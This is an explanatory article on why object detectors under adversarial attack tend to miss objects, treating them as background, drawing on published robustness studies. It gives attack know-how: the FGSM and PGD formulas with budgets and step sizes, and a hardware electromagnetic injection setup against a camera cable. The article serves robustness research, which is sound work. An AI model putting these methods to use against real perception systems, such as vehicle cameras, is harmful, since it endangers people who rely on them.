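# Why Object Detectors Under Adversarial Attack Mistake Objects for Background

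## How an object detector decides that a region is background

An object detector is a computer program, nowadays almost always a neural network, that finds and names the things in a picture. For each thing, it outputs a rectangle (the bounding box), a category label such as "dog", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The people who train a detector fix its list of categories in advance. COCO, a photograph collection used in much of the research, has 80 categories. Everything outside a detector's list is background. *What's in the Black Box?* (Miller, Moghadam and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a detector for people and dogs only, to which trees, fences and frisbees are all background. Distance from the camera does not matter, so a frisbee that fills half the picture is still background to that detector.

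Small, deliberately computed changes to an image can make a detector fail, often by causing it to report nothing where there is an object. Treating a real object as background is called background confusion. The opposite error, reporting an object in a region that has none, is a background false positive. Class confusion is detecting an object but assigning it the wrong class, such as calling a dog a horse.

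### From pixels to a list of boxes

An object detector might receive a photograph of a dog on a pavement, 640 pixels wide and 480 high. The first part of the detector, a convolutional network called the backbone, turns the pixels into a grid of features, which are lists of numbers that summarise the shapes and textures around each point. Most modern detectors compute this grid at several scales so that they can detect the dog whether it is close or far away.

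Next, the detector lays reference rectangles, called anchors, over the whole grid. *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) used three sizes and three shapes at every grid position, which gives roughly 20,000 anchors for a picture of 1000 by 600 pixels. Faster R-CNN is a two-stage detector. A small network first scores every anchor for objectness, meaning whether it holds any object at all, and passes only the best ones to the second stage as candidates. One-stage detectors such as RetinaNet skip this selection and treat every anchor as a candidate. For a picture the size of the dog photograph, Miller and colleagues count 1,000 candidates in Faster R-CNN and 163,206 in RetinaNet.

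Anchors rarely fit objects exactly, so another part of the network predicts a correction for each anchor. In Faster R-CNN the correction has four numbers. Two shift the anchor's centre by a fraction of its width and height, and two rescale its width and height exponentially. With a horizontal shift of 0.1 and a width scale value of 0.2, an anchor 100 pixels wide moves 10 pixels to the right and grows to about 122 pixels wide, since $e^{0.2} \approx 1.22$.

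A classifier then scores each candidate for every category on the list, and the detector drops any candidate whose scores all fall below a confidence threshold. Most of the picture becomes background at this step. Background is whatever the remaining boxes don't cover, and no component detects pavement or sky and labels it.

Several candidates on the dog usually survive, and the last step removes the duplicates. Non-maximum suppression sorts the boxes of one category by score, keeps the highest, deletes every other box that overlaps it too much, and repeats with the next box still on the list. The measure of overlap is intersection over union, or IoU. For two boxes $A$ and $B$,

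$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{\text{area}(A \cap B)}{\text{area}(A \cup B)}.$$

Intersection over union (IoU) is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not touch. Sliding a box sideways by a third of its width lowers its IoU with the original position to 0.5, a typical threshold both for deleting duplicates and for accepting a box as correct. Non-maximum suppression, which deletes duplicates, assumes that the best-placed box has the highest score. If a badly placed box on an object scores higher, suppression can delete the good one.

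### The forms that background takes

Detectors share this outline but represent background differently. The representation determines which output scores an attack must change to make the detector miss an object.

Faster R-CNN has an explicit background class and separates objects from background in two stages. The first stage ranks boxes by objectness, which Ren and colleagues define as belonging to one of the object categories rather than to background. It has no fixed cut-off score. It removes any box that overlaps a higher-ranked one by more than 0.7, which leaves about 2,000, and then keeps only the highest-ranked of these, 300 in many of their tests. An object whose boxes all rank too low to be kept never reaches the second stage.

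That second stage is an older detector. Girshick (2015), in *Fast R-CNN*, gave its classifier $K+1$ outputs: one for each of $K$ categories and one, numbered 0, for a "catch-all" background class. A softmax function turns the raw outputs $z_0, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=0}^{K} e^{z_j}}.$$

These probabilities sum to one, so raising the background probability lowers the total for the object categories. The confidence for category $k$ is $p_k$, and the detector reports an object only if this confidence reaches a threshold. It can therefore miss an object even when background is not the most probable class, and can still report one when it is. At a threshold of 0.25, a box with 0.6 on background and 0.3 on "dog" is reported as a dog, while a box with 0.4 on background and the rest spread thinly over many animals produces no detection.

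Girshick took the training examples for the background class from candidate boxes whose greatest overlap with any real object was between 0.1 and 0.5. The detector therefore learned what counts as background from boxes that contained part of an object, such as a dog's hindquarters or the edge of a bicycle, rather than from empty regions such as clear sky.

YOLOv3, a fast one-stage detector, puts the question "is anything here?" to a separate output. Redmon and Farhadi (2018), in *YOLOv3*, gave each candidate one objectness score and 80 class probabilities, each computed independently of the others. Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *TOG*, write out how the two combine. If candidate $i$ has objectness $C_i$ and probability $p_i^c$ for category $c$, its confidence is

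$$s_i = \max_c \; C_i \, p_i^c .$$

Suppose the dog's box has an objectness of 0.9 and a probability of 0.8 for "dog". Its confidence is the product of the two, 0.72. If the objectness falls to 0.2, the confidence drops to 0.16 and the detector discards the box at a threshold of 0.25, even though the probability for "dog" is still 0.8. Training reinforces this separation between objectness and class, because a candidate with no assigned object contributes an error for its objectness but none for its class probabilities or position. The class outputs over an empty pavement hardly matter as long as the objectness stays low.

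RetinaNet has no output for background. *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (Lin, Goyal and colleagues, 2017) gives each anchor $K$ separate scores, one per object category. Each score comes from a sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the scores need not sum to 1. During training, an anchor whose highest overlap with any object is below 0.4 has a target of zero for every category, and anchors with a highest overlap between 0.4 and 0.5 are ignored. An anchor therefore counts as background when all $K$ scores are low. In use, RetinaNet discards scores below 0.05 before it removes duplicates, a much more permissive threshold than 0.25.

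YOLOv8, a later YOLO model, works the same way. According to Ultralytics, which publishes it, each grid point outputs one score per category plus four groups of values for the sides of the box. With 80 categories and the default 16 values per side, that makes 144 numbers, none of which is an objectness score. In a copy of the code on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, each category score passes through its own sigmoid, so all 80 can be near zero at once. The main Ultralytics package also includes a "YOLOv3u" that combines the old YOLOv3 backbone with YOLOv8's output layers, so an experiment on that model tests a detector without objectness, despite the "YOLOv3" in its name.

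DETR, introduced by Carion, Massa and colleagues (2020) in *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers*, departs furthest from the outline because it uses neither anchors nor duplicate removal. The network has a fixed number of slots (100 in the COCO model, far more than most pictures need), and each slot outputs a box with either a category or the label "no object". In training, an algorithm pairs each real object with exactly one slot, choosing the pairing with the best overall fit, and the target for every leftover slot is "no object". Carion and colleagues compare this label to the background class of other detectors, but it applies to a slot rather than a place in the image. If two slots both put their boxes on the dog, "no object" is the correct label for one of them when the other is already paired with the dog.

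A "no object" label is not always final. When Carion and colleagues evaluated DETR on COCO, they replaced the label in every empty slot with the slot's second most probable category, at that category's low confidence. Because of how detection benchmarks are scored, this raised average precision by 2 points over discarding the empty slots.

### Recall, precision and mean average precision

To score a detector, researchers compare its boxes with boxes that people have drawn around the real objects. A reported box is a true positive if it has the right label, overlaps a real object by at least a set IoU (0.5 is the usual minimum), and no earlier box has already claimed that object. Any other reported box is a false positive. A real object left without a matching box is a false negative. Writing TP, FP and FN for the three counts,

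$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}.$$

Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its reported boxes that are correct. Both depend on the confidence threshold. Lowering the threshold lets more boxes through, which can raise recall but never reduce it, and usually lowers precision. Average precision covers all thresholds. It is the area under the curve of precision against recall, plotted by admitting the boxes of one category one at a time, from most to least confident. Mean average precision, or mAP, is the mean of these areas over all categories. The COCO benchmark also averages over ten IoU limits, from 0.5 to 0.95.

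Most papers on attacks report mAP, which is poor at distinguishing between kinds of error. Redmon and Farhadi complained that it depends only on the rank order of the boxes within each category. If an attack divides every dog score by eight, so that 0.8 becomes 0.1, the order is unchanged, and so is the average precision for dogs, provided the evaluation includes boxes with such low confidence. But a detector run at a threshold of 0.25 would no longer report any dogs. mAP can also fall sharply because of many false boxes, even when the detector still finds every real object.

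### The background row and column

A confusion matrix counts each kind of error separately. For an ordinary image classifier, it has one row and one column per category, and each cell counts how often images of one category received a particular label. A detector needs an extra row and column, both labelled "background", because it can miss objects or report boxes where there are none. In the version that Ultralytics publishes, columns stand for the truth and rows for the prediction, so the background row counts real objects that no reported box matched, and the background column counts reported boxes that matched no real object. The cell where they meet stays at zero because places with no object and no reported box can't be counted. Some tools swap the rows and columns. MathWorks, for example, puts the true categories in the rows, and a reader who overlooks this will mistake missed objects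 for false detections.

By default, the Ultralytics code keeps boxes with confidence above 0.25 and processes them from highest to lowest score. It matches each box to the real object it overlaps most, provided the IoU exceeds 0.5 and no earlier box has been matched to that object. The code ignores labels during matching so that a dog detected as a horse is counted in the cell for "true dog, predicted horse" and not in the background row.

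An object can be counted in the background row because its score is too low, because its box has a high score but sits too far to one side, or because duplicate removal deleted the one good box in favour of a worse-placed one. In the second case, the stray box is also counted separately in the background column. Only the first case is background confusion in the strict sense, since in the other two the detector did respond to the object. The background row is therefore an upper limit on background confusion.

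Suppose a detector is shown ten dogs. It labels six correctly, calls one a horse, and reports no box for the other three. Recall for "dog" is 6/10, or 0.6. The dog labelled as a horse lowers recall as much as each missed dog does, because it also lacks a correctly labelled box and so counts as a false negative for "dog". Its box is also a false positive for "horse". In the confusion matrix, the dog column has six in the dog row, one in the horse row and three in the background row. Any other mix of four such errors would give the same recall.

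| Ten dogs | Found | Called a horse | No box | Recall | Precision, all boxes | Share in background row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 6 | 1 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.86 | 0.3 |
| Only renaming | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Only silence | 6 | 0 | 4 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

The average precision for dogs is also about 0.6 in all three rows, provided the detector has no further dog boxes at lower scores. A fall in recall under attack therefore shows that the detector failed to find objects under their correct class, but not that it mistook them for background. Precision helps a little, because it falls when the detector gives an object the wrong class and not when it outputs no box, but it also falls when the detector reports objects that aren't there. Only counting misclassified objects separately from those with no matching box can distinguish the two errors.

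Even that count depends on the rules for matching boxes to objects. Suppose a detector draws two boxes around a dog, one labeled "horse" with confidence 0.8 and one labeled "dog" with confidence 0.6. Duplicate removal works within each category, so both boxes remain. The Ultralytics confusion matrix matches the dog to the more confident box and records a class confusion, whereas a per-category recall calculation matches it to the "dog" box and counts a success.

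### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a change to a picture, usually a small one, that an attacker computes in order to make a model err. Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, give the standard definition. Let $x$ be the picture, $y$ the correct answer, $\theta$ the weights of the network, and $L$ the loss, the number that training tries to make small. The attacker looks for a change $\delta$ that makes it large:

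$$\max_{\delta} \; L(x+\delta, \theta, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon .$$

The constraint is that no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$, the pixel budget. Chow and colleagues used $\epsilon = 0.031$ on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). This is about 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, a change that is hard to see.

To find $\delta$, the attacker runs the machinery of training with the roles exchanged. Training holds the picture fixed and adjusts the weights; the attack holds the weights fixed and adjusts the picture. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each pixel value, the direction in which a small change raises the loss. The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, takes one step in that direction and spends the whole budget on every pixel value:

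$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, \theta, y)\big).$$

To a first approximation, the FGSM step raises the loss by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient, and no other change of at most $\epsilon$ per value raises it more. An invisible change can have a large effect because these small contributions add up. A colour picture of 640 by 480 pixels has 921,600 values, and FGSM shifts almost all of them at once in the direction that raises the loss.

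The approximation holds only close to the original picture, however. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, therefore takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and computes the gradient afresh each time:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon \Big[ x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x_t, \theta, y)\big) \Big].$$

The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ moves any pixel value that is more than $\epsilon$ from the original back to the limit. Chow and colleagues took ten steps of 0.008, so a pixel value that moved in the same direction every time would reach the limit on the fourth step. Their update has a minus sign where this one has a plus because they lower the loss for an answer they chose, instead of raising the loss for the correct answer.

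The choice of answer separates the main kinds of attack:

- An untargeted attack raises the detector's error and leaves open which error results.
- A vanishing attack aims to make the detector report no object where one stands.
- A mislabelling attack aims to keep the box and change the name.
- A fabrication attack aims to fill the picture with objects that are not there.

A vanishing attack aims to make the detector mistake objects for background, so this error is expected to be frequent. The form of the loss only partly explains why untargeted attacks often cause it too. In Faster R-CNN, the classification loss on a box that holds a dog is $-\log p_{\text{dog}}$. It rises by the same amount whether the lost probability goes to background or to "horse", so the formula favours neither error. YOLOv3's loss has a separate objectness term. Raising it lowers the scores of boxes with objects and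 raises those of empty boxes, which pushes the detector towards both missing real objects and detecting objects that are not there. Which error is more common then depends on the attack and on the trained network, including its threshold and the balance of its training examples.

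## Measured errors when the attack does not choose the outcome

In *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Driving Systems*, Al Islam and El-Wakeel (2026) attacked the detector that guides a small robot car and tabulated its mistakes. This is the most direct way to find out which errors an untargeted attack causes.

### Signs, lights and vehicles on a model road

The car, a Duckiebot, sends camera frames of 640 by 640 pixels to a server, where YOLOv8n, the smallest model in the YOLOv8 family, looks for vehicles, traffic lights, signs and obstacles. Al Islam and El-Wakeel had 2,414 annotated frames. They trained the network on 70% of them and kept the rest, about 720, for testing. The simulated attacker knew the network's weights and altered each frame just before detection, using FGSM or PGD to raise YOLOv8's ordinary training loss, which adds up errors in the category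 scores and in the position of the boxes. The pixel budgets were 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04, and PGD took ten steps of 0.01. (The paper equates the largest budget with 8 of 255 brightness steps, though 0.04 is closer to 10.)

At the largest attack budget, precision fell from 0.73 on clean frames to 0.38 under FGSM and 0.22 under PGD. Recall fell from 0.68 to 0.46 under FGSM and 0.15 under PGD.

The confusion matrices, which Al Islam and El-Wakeel computed at the middle budget of 0.02, give a better idea of where the lost objects went. Under FGSM, the correct entries shrank and predictions shifted towards background, as background confusion would produce. Under PGD, objects of the classes "Stop", "Traffic Light" and "Intersection" were often mistaken for "Vehicle" as well as for background. Falling confidence cannot explain a stop sign detected as a vehicle, because the vehicle score must have risen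 above the threshold. Al Islam and El-Wakeel plausibly conclude from the matrices that PGD disrupts the internal features that separate the classes, but they did not examine those features. They also give only the direction of the shifts in their text, so it is unclear whether more stop signs were mistaken for vehicles or for background.

An example frame with two vehicles and a traffic light shows the same difference. FGSM gradually lowered the detector's confidence until it missed vehicles, while most of the boxes stayed in place. PGD produced false boxes at smaller budgets, and at larger ones it made the detector miss vehicles and traffic lights entirely.

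### The same rates as counts

Precision and recall are easier to compare as numbers of boxes. If a detector with recall $R$ and precision $P$ faces 100 objects, it finds $100R$ of them correctly, and its number of wrong boxes is

$$100\,R\left(\frac{1}{P} - 1\right).$$

For the clean frames and the largest budget, this gives:

| Per 100 objects | Correctly found | Not correctly found | Wrong boxes | All boxes |
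|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 68 | 32 | 25 | 93 |
| FGSM, 0.04 | 46 | 54 | 75 | 121 |
| PGD, 0.04 | 15 | 85 | 53 | 68 |

Both attacks reduce YOLOv8's correct detections and add wrong boxes. Under FGSM, it makes 22 fewer correct detections and produces 50 more wrong boxes, so wrong boxes are the most common new error. Under PGD, it makes 53 fewer correct detections and produces 28 more wrong boxes. Mistaking more objects for background would not by itself add wrong boxes. Raising YOLOv8's loss can cause missed objects and wrong boxes at once, as it can in YOLOv3.

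The counts also give a minimum for the number of objects that PGD made disappear. A wrong box may misname an object, be badly placed, or match no object at all. Even if each of the 53 wrong boxes belonged to a different object that the detector had found but misnamed or misplaced, they would account for only 53 of the 85 failures, and the other 32 objects would have no box. The clean detector failed on 32 objects for all reasons combined. The same reasoning gives no minimum for FGSM, because its 75 wrong boxes outnumber its 54 failures.

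These counts are illustrative. Detection software often averages precision and recall over classes, and the average can differ a lot from the value for all objects together. If a detector finds 81 of 90 vehicles and 1 of 10 stop signs, its class-averaged recall is 0.5, although it has found 82 of the 100 objects. Al Islam and El-Wakeel do not state which average, confidence threshold or IoU limit they used. Averaging alone is unlikely to explain the large rise in wrong boxes under FGSM, but the lower bound of 32 could easily change.

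Unsurprisingly, FGSM and PGD lead to different mixtures of errors. In *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*, Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020) remark that the exact effect of an untargeted attack varies with the image and the attack algorithm. *Adversarial Attacks on Faster R-CNN Model for Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* tested both attacks on street scenes from the ApolloScape dataset, where PGD raised the rate of false detections and FGSM had a more limited effect. On the Duckiebot frames, PGD also left a larger share of wrong boxes (78% of all boxes, against 62% for FGSM), although FGSM produced a greater number of wrong boxes.

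### Interference with the camera

A disturbance can also be untargeted because nobody computed it from the detector. In *Understanding Impacts of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Object Detection*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) held a magnetic probe about 2 cm from the cable between an image sensor and its microcontroller and sent a 32.5 MHz signal through the probe at about 3 watts. The cable picks up the signal like an antenna, which corrupts some bits of the image. The hardware then discards each faulty row of pixels and moves later rows up to fill the gap. Because neighbouring rows sit behind different colour filters, the camera misreads the colours after a missing row, and coloured strips appear across the picture.

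Zhang and colleagues took 94 pairs of photographs from a bridge over a road, one of each pair with the signal and one without. They added 85 pairs from an earlier dataset, whose makers had photographed traffic pictures replayed on a monitor. They then counted missed and false persons, cars, trucks and buses for three detectors: Faster R-CNN, YOLOv8 and Co-DETR, a descendant of DETR. Each detector ran once with its original COCO training and once after further training (fine-tuning) on the undisturbed photographs. Adding up their counts over the four categories gives:

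| Detector and training | Real scenes: missed | Real scenes: false | Replayed scenes: missed | Replayed scenes: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, COCO only | 123 | 29 | 23 | 63 |
| Faster R-CNN, fine-tuned | 35 | 3 | 39 | 6 |
| YOLOv8, COCO only | 149 | 26 | 74 | 24 |
| YOLOv8, fine-tuned | 92 | 38 | 94 | 1 |
| Co-DETR, COCO only | 76 | 10 | 50 | 20 |
| Co-DETR, fine-tuned | 8 | 1 | 6 | 0 |

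Misses outnumber false boxes in eleven of the twelve comparisons, usually by a wide margin. The results probably differ from those for FGSM because the strips only damage the image, whereas a gradient attack also searches for pixel changes that raise scores where there is no object.

Some of the missed objects may have been detected but given the wrong label, which counts as both a miss and a false box. The COCO-trained Faster R-CNN missed 123 objects in real scenes and produced 29 false boxes, so even if every false box was a mislabelled object, 94 misses would remain. A few of those could still be mislabelled objects, because the detector has 80 categories and the count covers only four. A car labelled "boat" would therefore count as a missed car but not as a false box. Zhang and colleagues also removed by hand the errors they did not attribute to the interference, so the totals depend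 on their judgement.

Of the 38 false boxes that the fine-tuned YOLOv8 produced on real scenes, 34 were labelled as trucks. Zhang and colleagues made a heat map of the image regions that drove one of these detections, and they think the network mistakes large coloured strips for parts of trucks. But the detector also missed 92 objects, so misses were still its main error. The YOLOv8 fine-tuned for the replayed scenes reported no false trucks, and the COCO-trained version reported 12 and 11 on the two sets. The false trucks therefore look like a quirk of one network fine-tuned on fewer than a hundred photographs from one bridge, and Zhang and colleagues mention overfitting.

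The exception among the twelve is harder to dismiss. On real scenes, the COCO-trained Faster R-CNN missed four times as many objects as it falsely detected. On replayed scenes, it falsely detected nearly three times as many as it missed, and 45 of the false detections were cars. The weights and the kind of interference were the same in both cases, and only the pictures differed.

### Transformer detectors

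Co-DETR made fewer errors than the two convolutional detectors in most of these comparisons, and most of its errors were misses. Other evidence on transformers is limited, despite the number of attacks on them, because most papers on these attacks report only one accuracy figure.

Li, Chen and Hu (2023) separate the errors by type in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*. They compared Faster R-CNN, the one-stage detector FCOS and DN-DETR, a faster-training variant of DETR, on 5,000 COCO images. Their attack used 20 steps of PGD with a budget of 4 brightness levels out of 255 and raised only the classification loss. They sorted the errors with COCO's analysis tool, which relaxes the scoring rules in stages. It first stops penalizing badly placed boxes, then boxes labelled as a similar category, then boxes with any other wrong label, and then boxes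 on background. The area that each stage adds under the precision-recall curve measures how much that kind of error had lowered the score, and any area still missing at the end counts as false negatives.

For all three detectors, the attack mainly caused false negatives and background false positives. These were also the main errors on the Duckiebot frames, but here the three detectors have quite different designs and the dataset is much more varied. The false negatives can include misclassified objects, because the analysis ignores a box with the wrong class but the object still has no correct box. But widespread misclassification would also have increased the errors in the two stages for wrong classes, and the main increases were elsewhere.

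Li and colleagues had hardened these detectors by adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked pictures. Under attack, the hardened Faster R-CNN fell from 49.3 to 25.5 in average precision at an IoU threshold of 0.5, and the hardened DN-DETR fell from 49.1 to 27.7. Ordinary versions of both started near 62 and fell to 0.1 and 0.2. The breakdown therefore describes detectors that keep about half their accuracy under attack. An ordinary detector, whose accuracy drops almost to zero, may make each type of error in different proportions.

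Li and colleagues also tried an attack on box positions alone. It reduced the ordinary Faster R-CNN to 0.1 as well, though it did not target category scores. Some of the objects lost this way may have had a confident box in the wrong place, and a confusion matrix would also count those in the background row.

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers* (Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu, 2024) reports recall as well as precision for four versions of DETR. With a budget of 0.03 on COCO, FGSM lowered the average recall of the smallest version from 0.574 to 0.492, and PGD lowered it to 0.209. DETR's usual scoring replaces a "no object" label with the slot's best real category, and average recall takes up to 100 boxes per picture, however low their confidence. So if an attack leaves a slot's box on a dog and gives it 0.98 for "no object", 0.01 for "dog" and less for everything else,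 the dog still counts as found. If Nazeri and colleagues used this scoring, most of the recall lost under PGD must have been lost because another category scored higher than the right one or because the boxes moved, rather than because DETR labelled objects "no object". Scores for "no object" may also have risen, but average recall would not measure that.

Mean average precision is even less informative here. In *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*, Yahn, Tekin and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve transformer detectors on COCO with a method that learns which pixels are most worth changing. They cut DETR's mean average precision from 42.1 to 4.1, and that of the most resistant model, DETA, from 62.9 to 25.6. They counted an attack on an object as successful if its box overlapped the true one too little or its class was wrong, with background among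 the possible classes. This criterion does not distinguish a dog that is no longer detected from one that is misplaced or labelled a horse.

One recent comparison counts wrong names separately, and it suggests that a transformer may rename objects more often than a convolutional detector does. In *A Comparative Analysis of CNN and Vision Transformer Object Detectors*, Wang, Elhenawy and colleagues (2026) tested the convolutional detector YOLO11m and the transformer RT-DETR on APRICOT, a set of pictures with adversarial patches in the scene. RT-DETR produced 406 misclassifications and YOLO11m 123, which Wang and colleagues interpret as greater resilience to misclassification in the convolutional network. But RT-DETR also had more "robust detections", 1,417 against 1,052. If no object belongs to both groups, RT-DETR responded to 1,823 objects and YOLO11m to 1,175, so YOLO11m's count of wrong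 names may be low partly because it gave some objects no name. Among the objects each detector responded to, RT-DETR's share of wrong names was still about twice as high, 22% against 10%. A patch also differs from a faint change to the whole picture, and its designer may have intended a particular error.

### Dataset, threshold and model size

The Duckiebot matrices come from a single kind of scene, with a handful of classes. Frames from one car's camera on a model road probably resemble one another, so the 720 test frames hold less independent evidence than 720 unrelated photographs would. The matrices show that an untargeted attack can push predictions towards background, but not how often it does so on other pictures. Results can vary widely between datasets. In tests by Nazeri and colleagues, FGSM with a budget of 0.05 made the smallest DETR lose 20% of its average recall on COCO and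 43% on KITTI, a set of driving scenes for which they had retrained the network. In tests by Li and colleagues, the hardened detectors under attack kept around 55% of their average precision on large objects but only about 40% on small ones, so an attack is likely to cause more misses in a dataset full of distant pedestrians than in one full of nearby cars.

A confusion matrix also describes the detector at only one confidence threshold. *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (2024) shows a picture in which a detector with a threshold of 0.50 found no objects after 75 rounds of the attack, while one with a threshold of 0.25 still reported objects, but inaccurately. A matrix at the higher threshold would record only misses, while one at the lower threshold could record misplaced or misnamed boxes for the same objects. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial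 Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026), which tests patches against a detector for radar images, avoids some of this ambiguity by listing "confidence drop", where the detector still finds the object but with a low score, separately from missed detections and false alarms. The shift towards background that Al Islam and El-Wakeel saw under FGSM could be largely a confidence drop, since most boxes in their example frame stayed in place. Repeating the matrix at several thresholds would test this.

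YOLOv8n is the smallest of the five YOLOv8 models, and larger networks can respond differently. In *Delving into YOLO Object Detection Models*, Apostolidis and Papakostas (2025) ran FGSM and PGD on every available size of the YOLO models from YOLOv3 to YOLOv11, using 5,000 COCO images. The large versions of YOLOX, one of the models tested, kept their accuracy best. The measure was again mean average precision, so it remains unknown whether a larger network mistakes fewer objects for background, detects fewer objects that aren't there, or both.

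## Tracing missed objects to the part of the detector that failed

A confusion matrix counts the objects that a detector missed but does not show which part of the detector failed. Miller and colleagues devised a test that traces each missed object to one step, using the boxes and scores that the detector computes on the way to its output. They applied the test to Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet on unattacked pictures, so their results show how common background confusion is without an attack.

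### Five ways to lose an object

Miller and colleagues count an object as missed if no reported box has the right label, a confidence of at least 0.3 and an IoU of at least 0.5 with the object. A detector that uses anchors can miss an object in five ways:

- No candidate box fits the object, where fitting means an IoU of at least 0.5 (proposal failure).
- A candidate fits, but the network's last correction moves the box off the object (regression failure).
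- A corrected box fits, but no fitting box scores 0.3 or more for any category.
- A fitting box reaches 0.3, but only for a wrong category (class confusion).
- A fitting box reaches 0.3 for the right category, but duplicate removal deletes it in favour of a worse-placed box (suppression). Miller and colleagues call this a failure of "classifier calibration", because the better-placed box should have had the higher score.

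The test works backwards from the end of this chain. Let $c$ be the object's true category, $F$ the set of corrected boxes that fit the object, and $s_{i,k}$ the score of box $i$ for category $k$ before duplicate removal. If $F$ contains at least one box, the cause is

$$\begin{cases} \text{suppression} & \text{if } s_{i,c} \ge 0.3 \text{ for some } i \in F, \\ \text{class confusion} & \text{otherwise, if } s_{i,k} \ge 0.3 \text{ for some } i \in F \text{ and } k \ne c, \\ \text{background classification} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

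If $F$ is empty, the test checks the candidates as they were before their last correction. The cause is a regression failure if one of them fits the object and a proposal failure if none does.

Suppose Faster R-CNN misses a dog, and the boxes that fit the dog score at most 0.2 for "dog" and 0.1 for "horse". The cause is background classification. If the top "horse" score were 0.4 instead, the cause would be class confusion, and if the top "dog" score were 0.6, it would be suppression.

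Background classification therefore covers all classifier failures that fit neither of the other two categories. It includes boxes whose probability is spread thinly over several animal classes, even if background is their least probable class. The rule for class confusion can also include too much. If a chair stands against a table, a box around the chair may also overlap the table by more than 0.5. A missed table then counts as class confusion because of the "chair" score, even if the detector never responded to the table. In *Why Object Detectors Fail*, a follow-up on five datasets, Miller, Goode and colleagues (2022) found that class confusion is more common among large missed objects, and they suspect that overlaps of this kind are the cause.

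*DExT* (2022), a toolkit for explaining detections, gives an example of background classification in SSD512, another one-stage detector. SSD512 misses a person beside a boat, and its classifier labels the closest box as background. The pixels that most influenced this decision cover the whole person and part of the boat, so the decision was based on the right part of the image.

### Results on unattacked pictures

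Miller and colleagues tested both detectors on COCO and on ExDark, a collection of low-light photographs from the internet. The five causes are shares of all missed objects:

| Detector and dataset | Objects missed | Proposal | Regression | Background | Class confusion | Suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | 30.0% | 20.0% | 2.5% | 58.2% | 12.2% | 7.1% |
| RetinaNet, COCO | 32.7% | 5.9% | 0.1% | 77.9% | 9.5% | 6.6% |
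| Faster R-CNN, ExDark | 28.4% | 7.1% | 2.3% | 54.0% | 23.0% | 13.6% |
| RetinaNet, ExDark | 30.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 66.9% | 20.4% | 12.7% |

(Elsewhere in the paper, the miss rate of Faster R-CNN on COCO is 28.8%.)

Background classification is the largest cause in every row. Miller and colleagues link RetinaNet's higher share to the excess of background boxes, which its classifier has to reject without help from a proposal network. But part of the gap comes from how the test sorts failures. Faster R-CNN also treats an object as background when every box on it has too little objectness to reach the second stage, but the test counts this as a proposal failure. Adding proposal failures to background classifications narrows the gap on COCO, giving 78.2% for Faster R-CNN and 83.8% for RetinaNet. The sum overstates background confusion, because some proposal failures involve badly fitting boxes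 rather than low objectness, and Miller and colleagues do not separate the two.

Background classification caused an even larger share of misses on pictures from the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a contest in which robots search tunnels and caves for objects such as helmets, ropes and drills. It caused 82.8% of Faster R-CNN's misses and 94.6% of RetinaNet's. These detectors had trained on about 28,000 pictures collected for the contest, and they missed 17.2% and 16.5% of the objects. Multiplying each detector's miss rate by its share of misses due to background classification shows that Faster R-CNN lost about 14% of all underground objects this way, compared with about 17% on COCO, and RetinaNet lost about 16%, compared with 25%. Background classification made up a larger share of the misses underground because the other failures nearly disappeared.

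Class confusion was the most common cause of misses on iCubWorld, whose images show a person rotating objects in front of a humanoid robot. In the 2,400 images that Miller and colleagues used, which show books, bottles and cups, it accounted for about 56% of Faster R-CNN's misses and 64% of RetinaNet's. Both detectors were trained on COCO, and Miller and colleagues suspect that COCO has too few pictures of objects at such angles.

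In the follow-up by Miller and colleagues, background classification was the most common reason for missed objects on four of the five datasets. The exception was ObjectNet, where each picture shows one prominent object, often in an odd position. Background classification had its highest share on COD10K, a set of pictures of camouflaged animals and people. Detectors were more likely to lose small objects at the proposal stage. Faster R-CNN missed sheep mostly through class confusion, while RetinaNet missed them mostly through background classification.

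Changing the backbone made little difference. Across three backbones, from ResNet-50 to the more powerful ResNeXt-101, background classification caused 58% to 59% of Faster R-CNN's misses on COCO and about 78% of RetinaNet's. Miller and colleagues infer that the causes depend mostly on the architecture or the training method. But all three backbones are closely related, and the backbone may matter more under attack. When Li and colleagues replaced ResNet-50 with the newer ConvNeXt-T in their hardened detectors, average precision under attack rose by 4 to 7 points. Changing the detector while keeping ResNet-50 changed average precision by at most 2.5 points. The perturbations in their study also transferred better between detectors with the same kind of backbone. These results do not show whether the causes of misses changed too.

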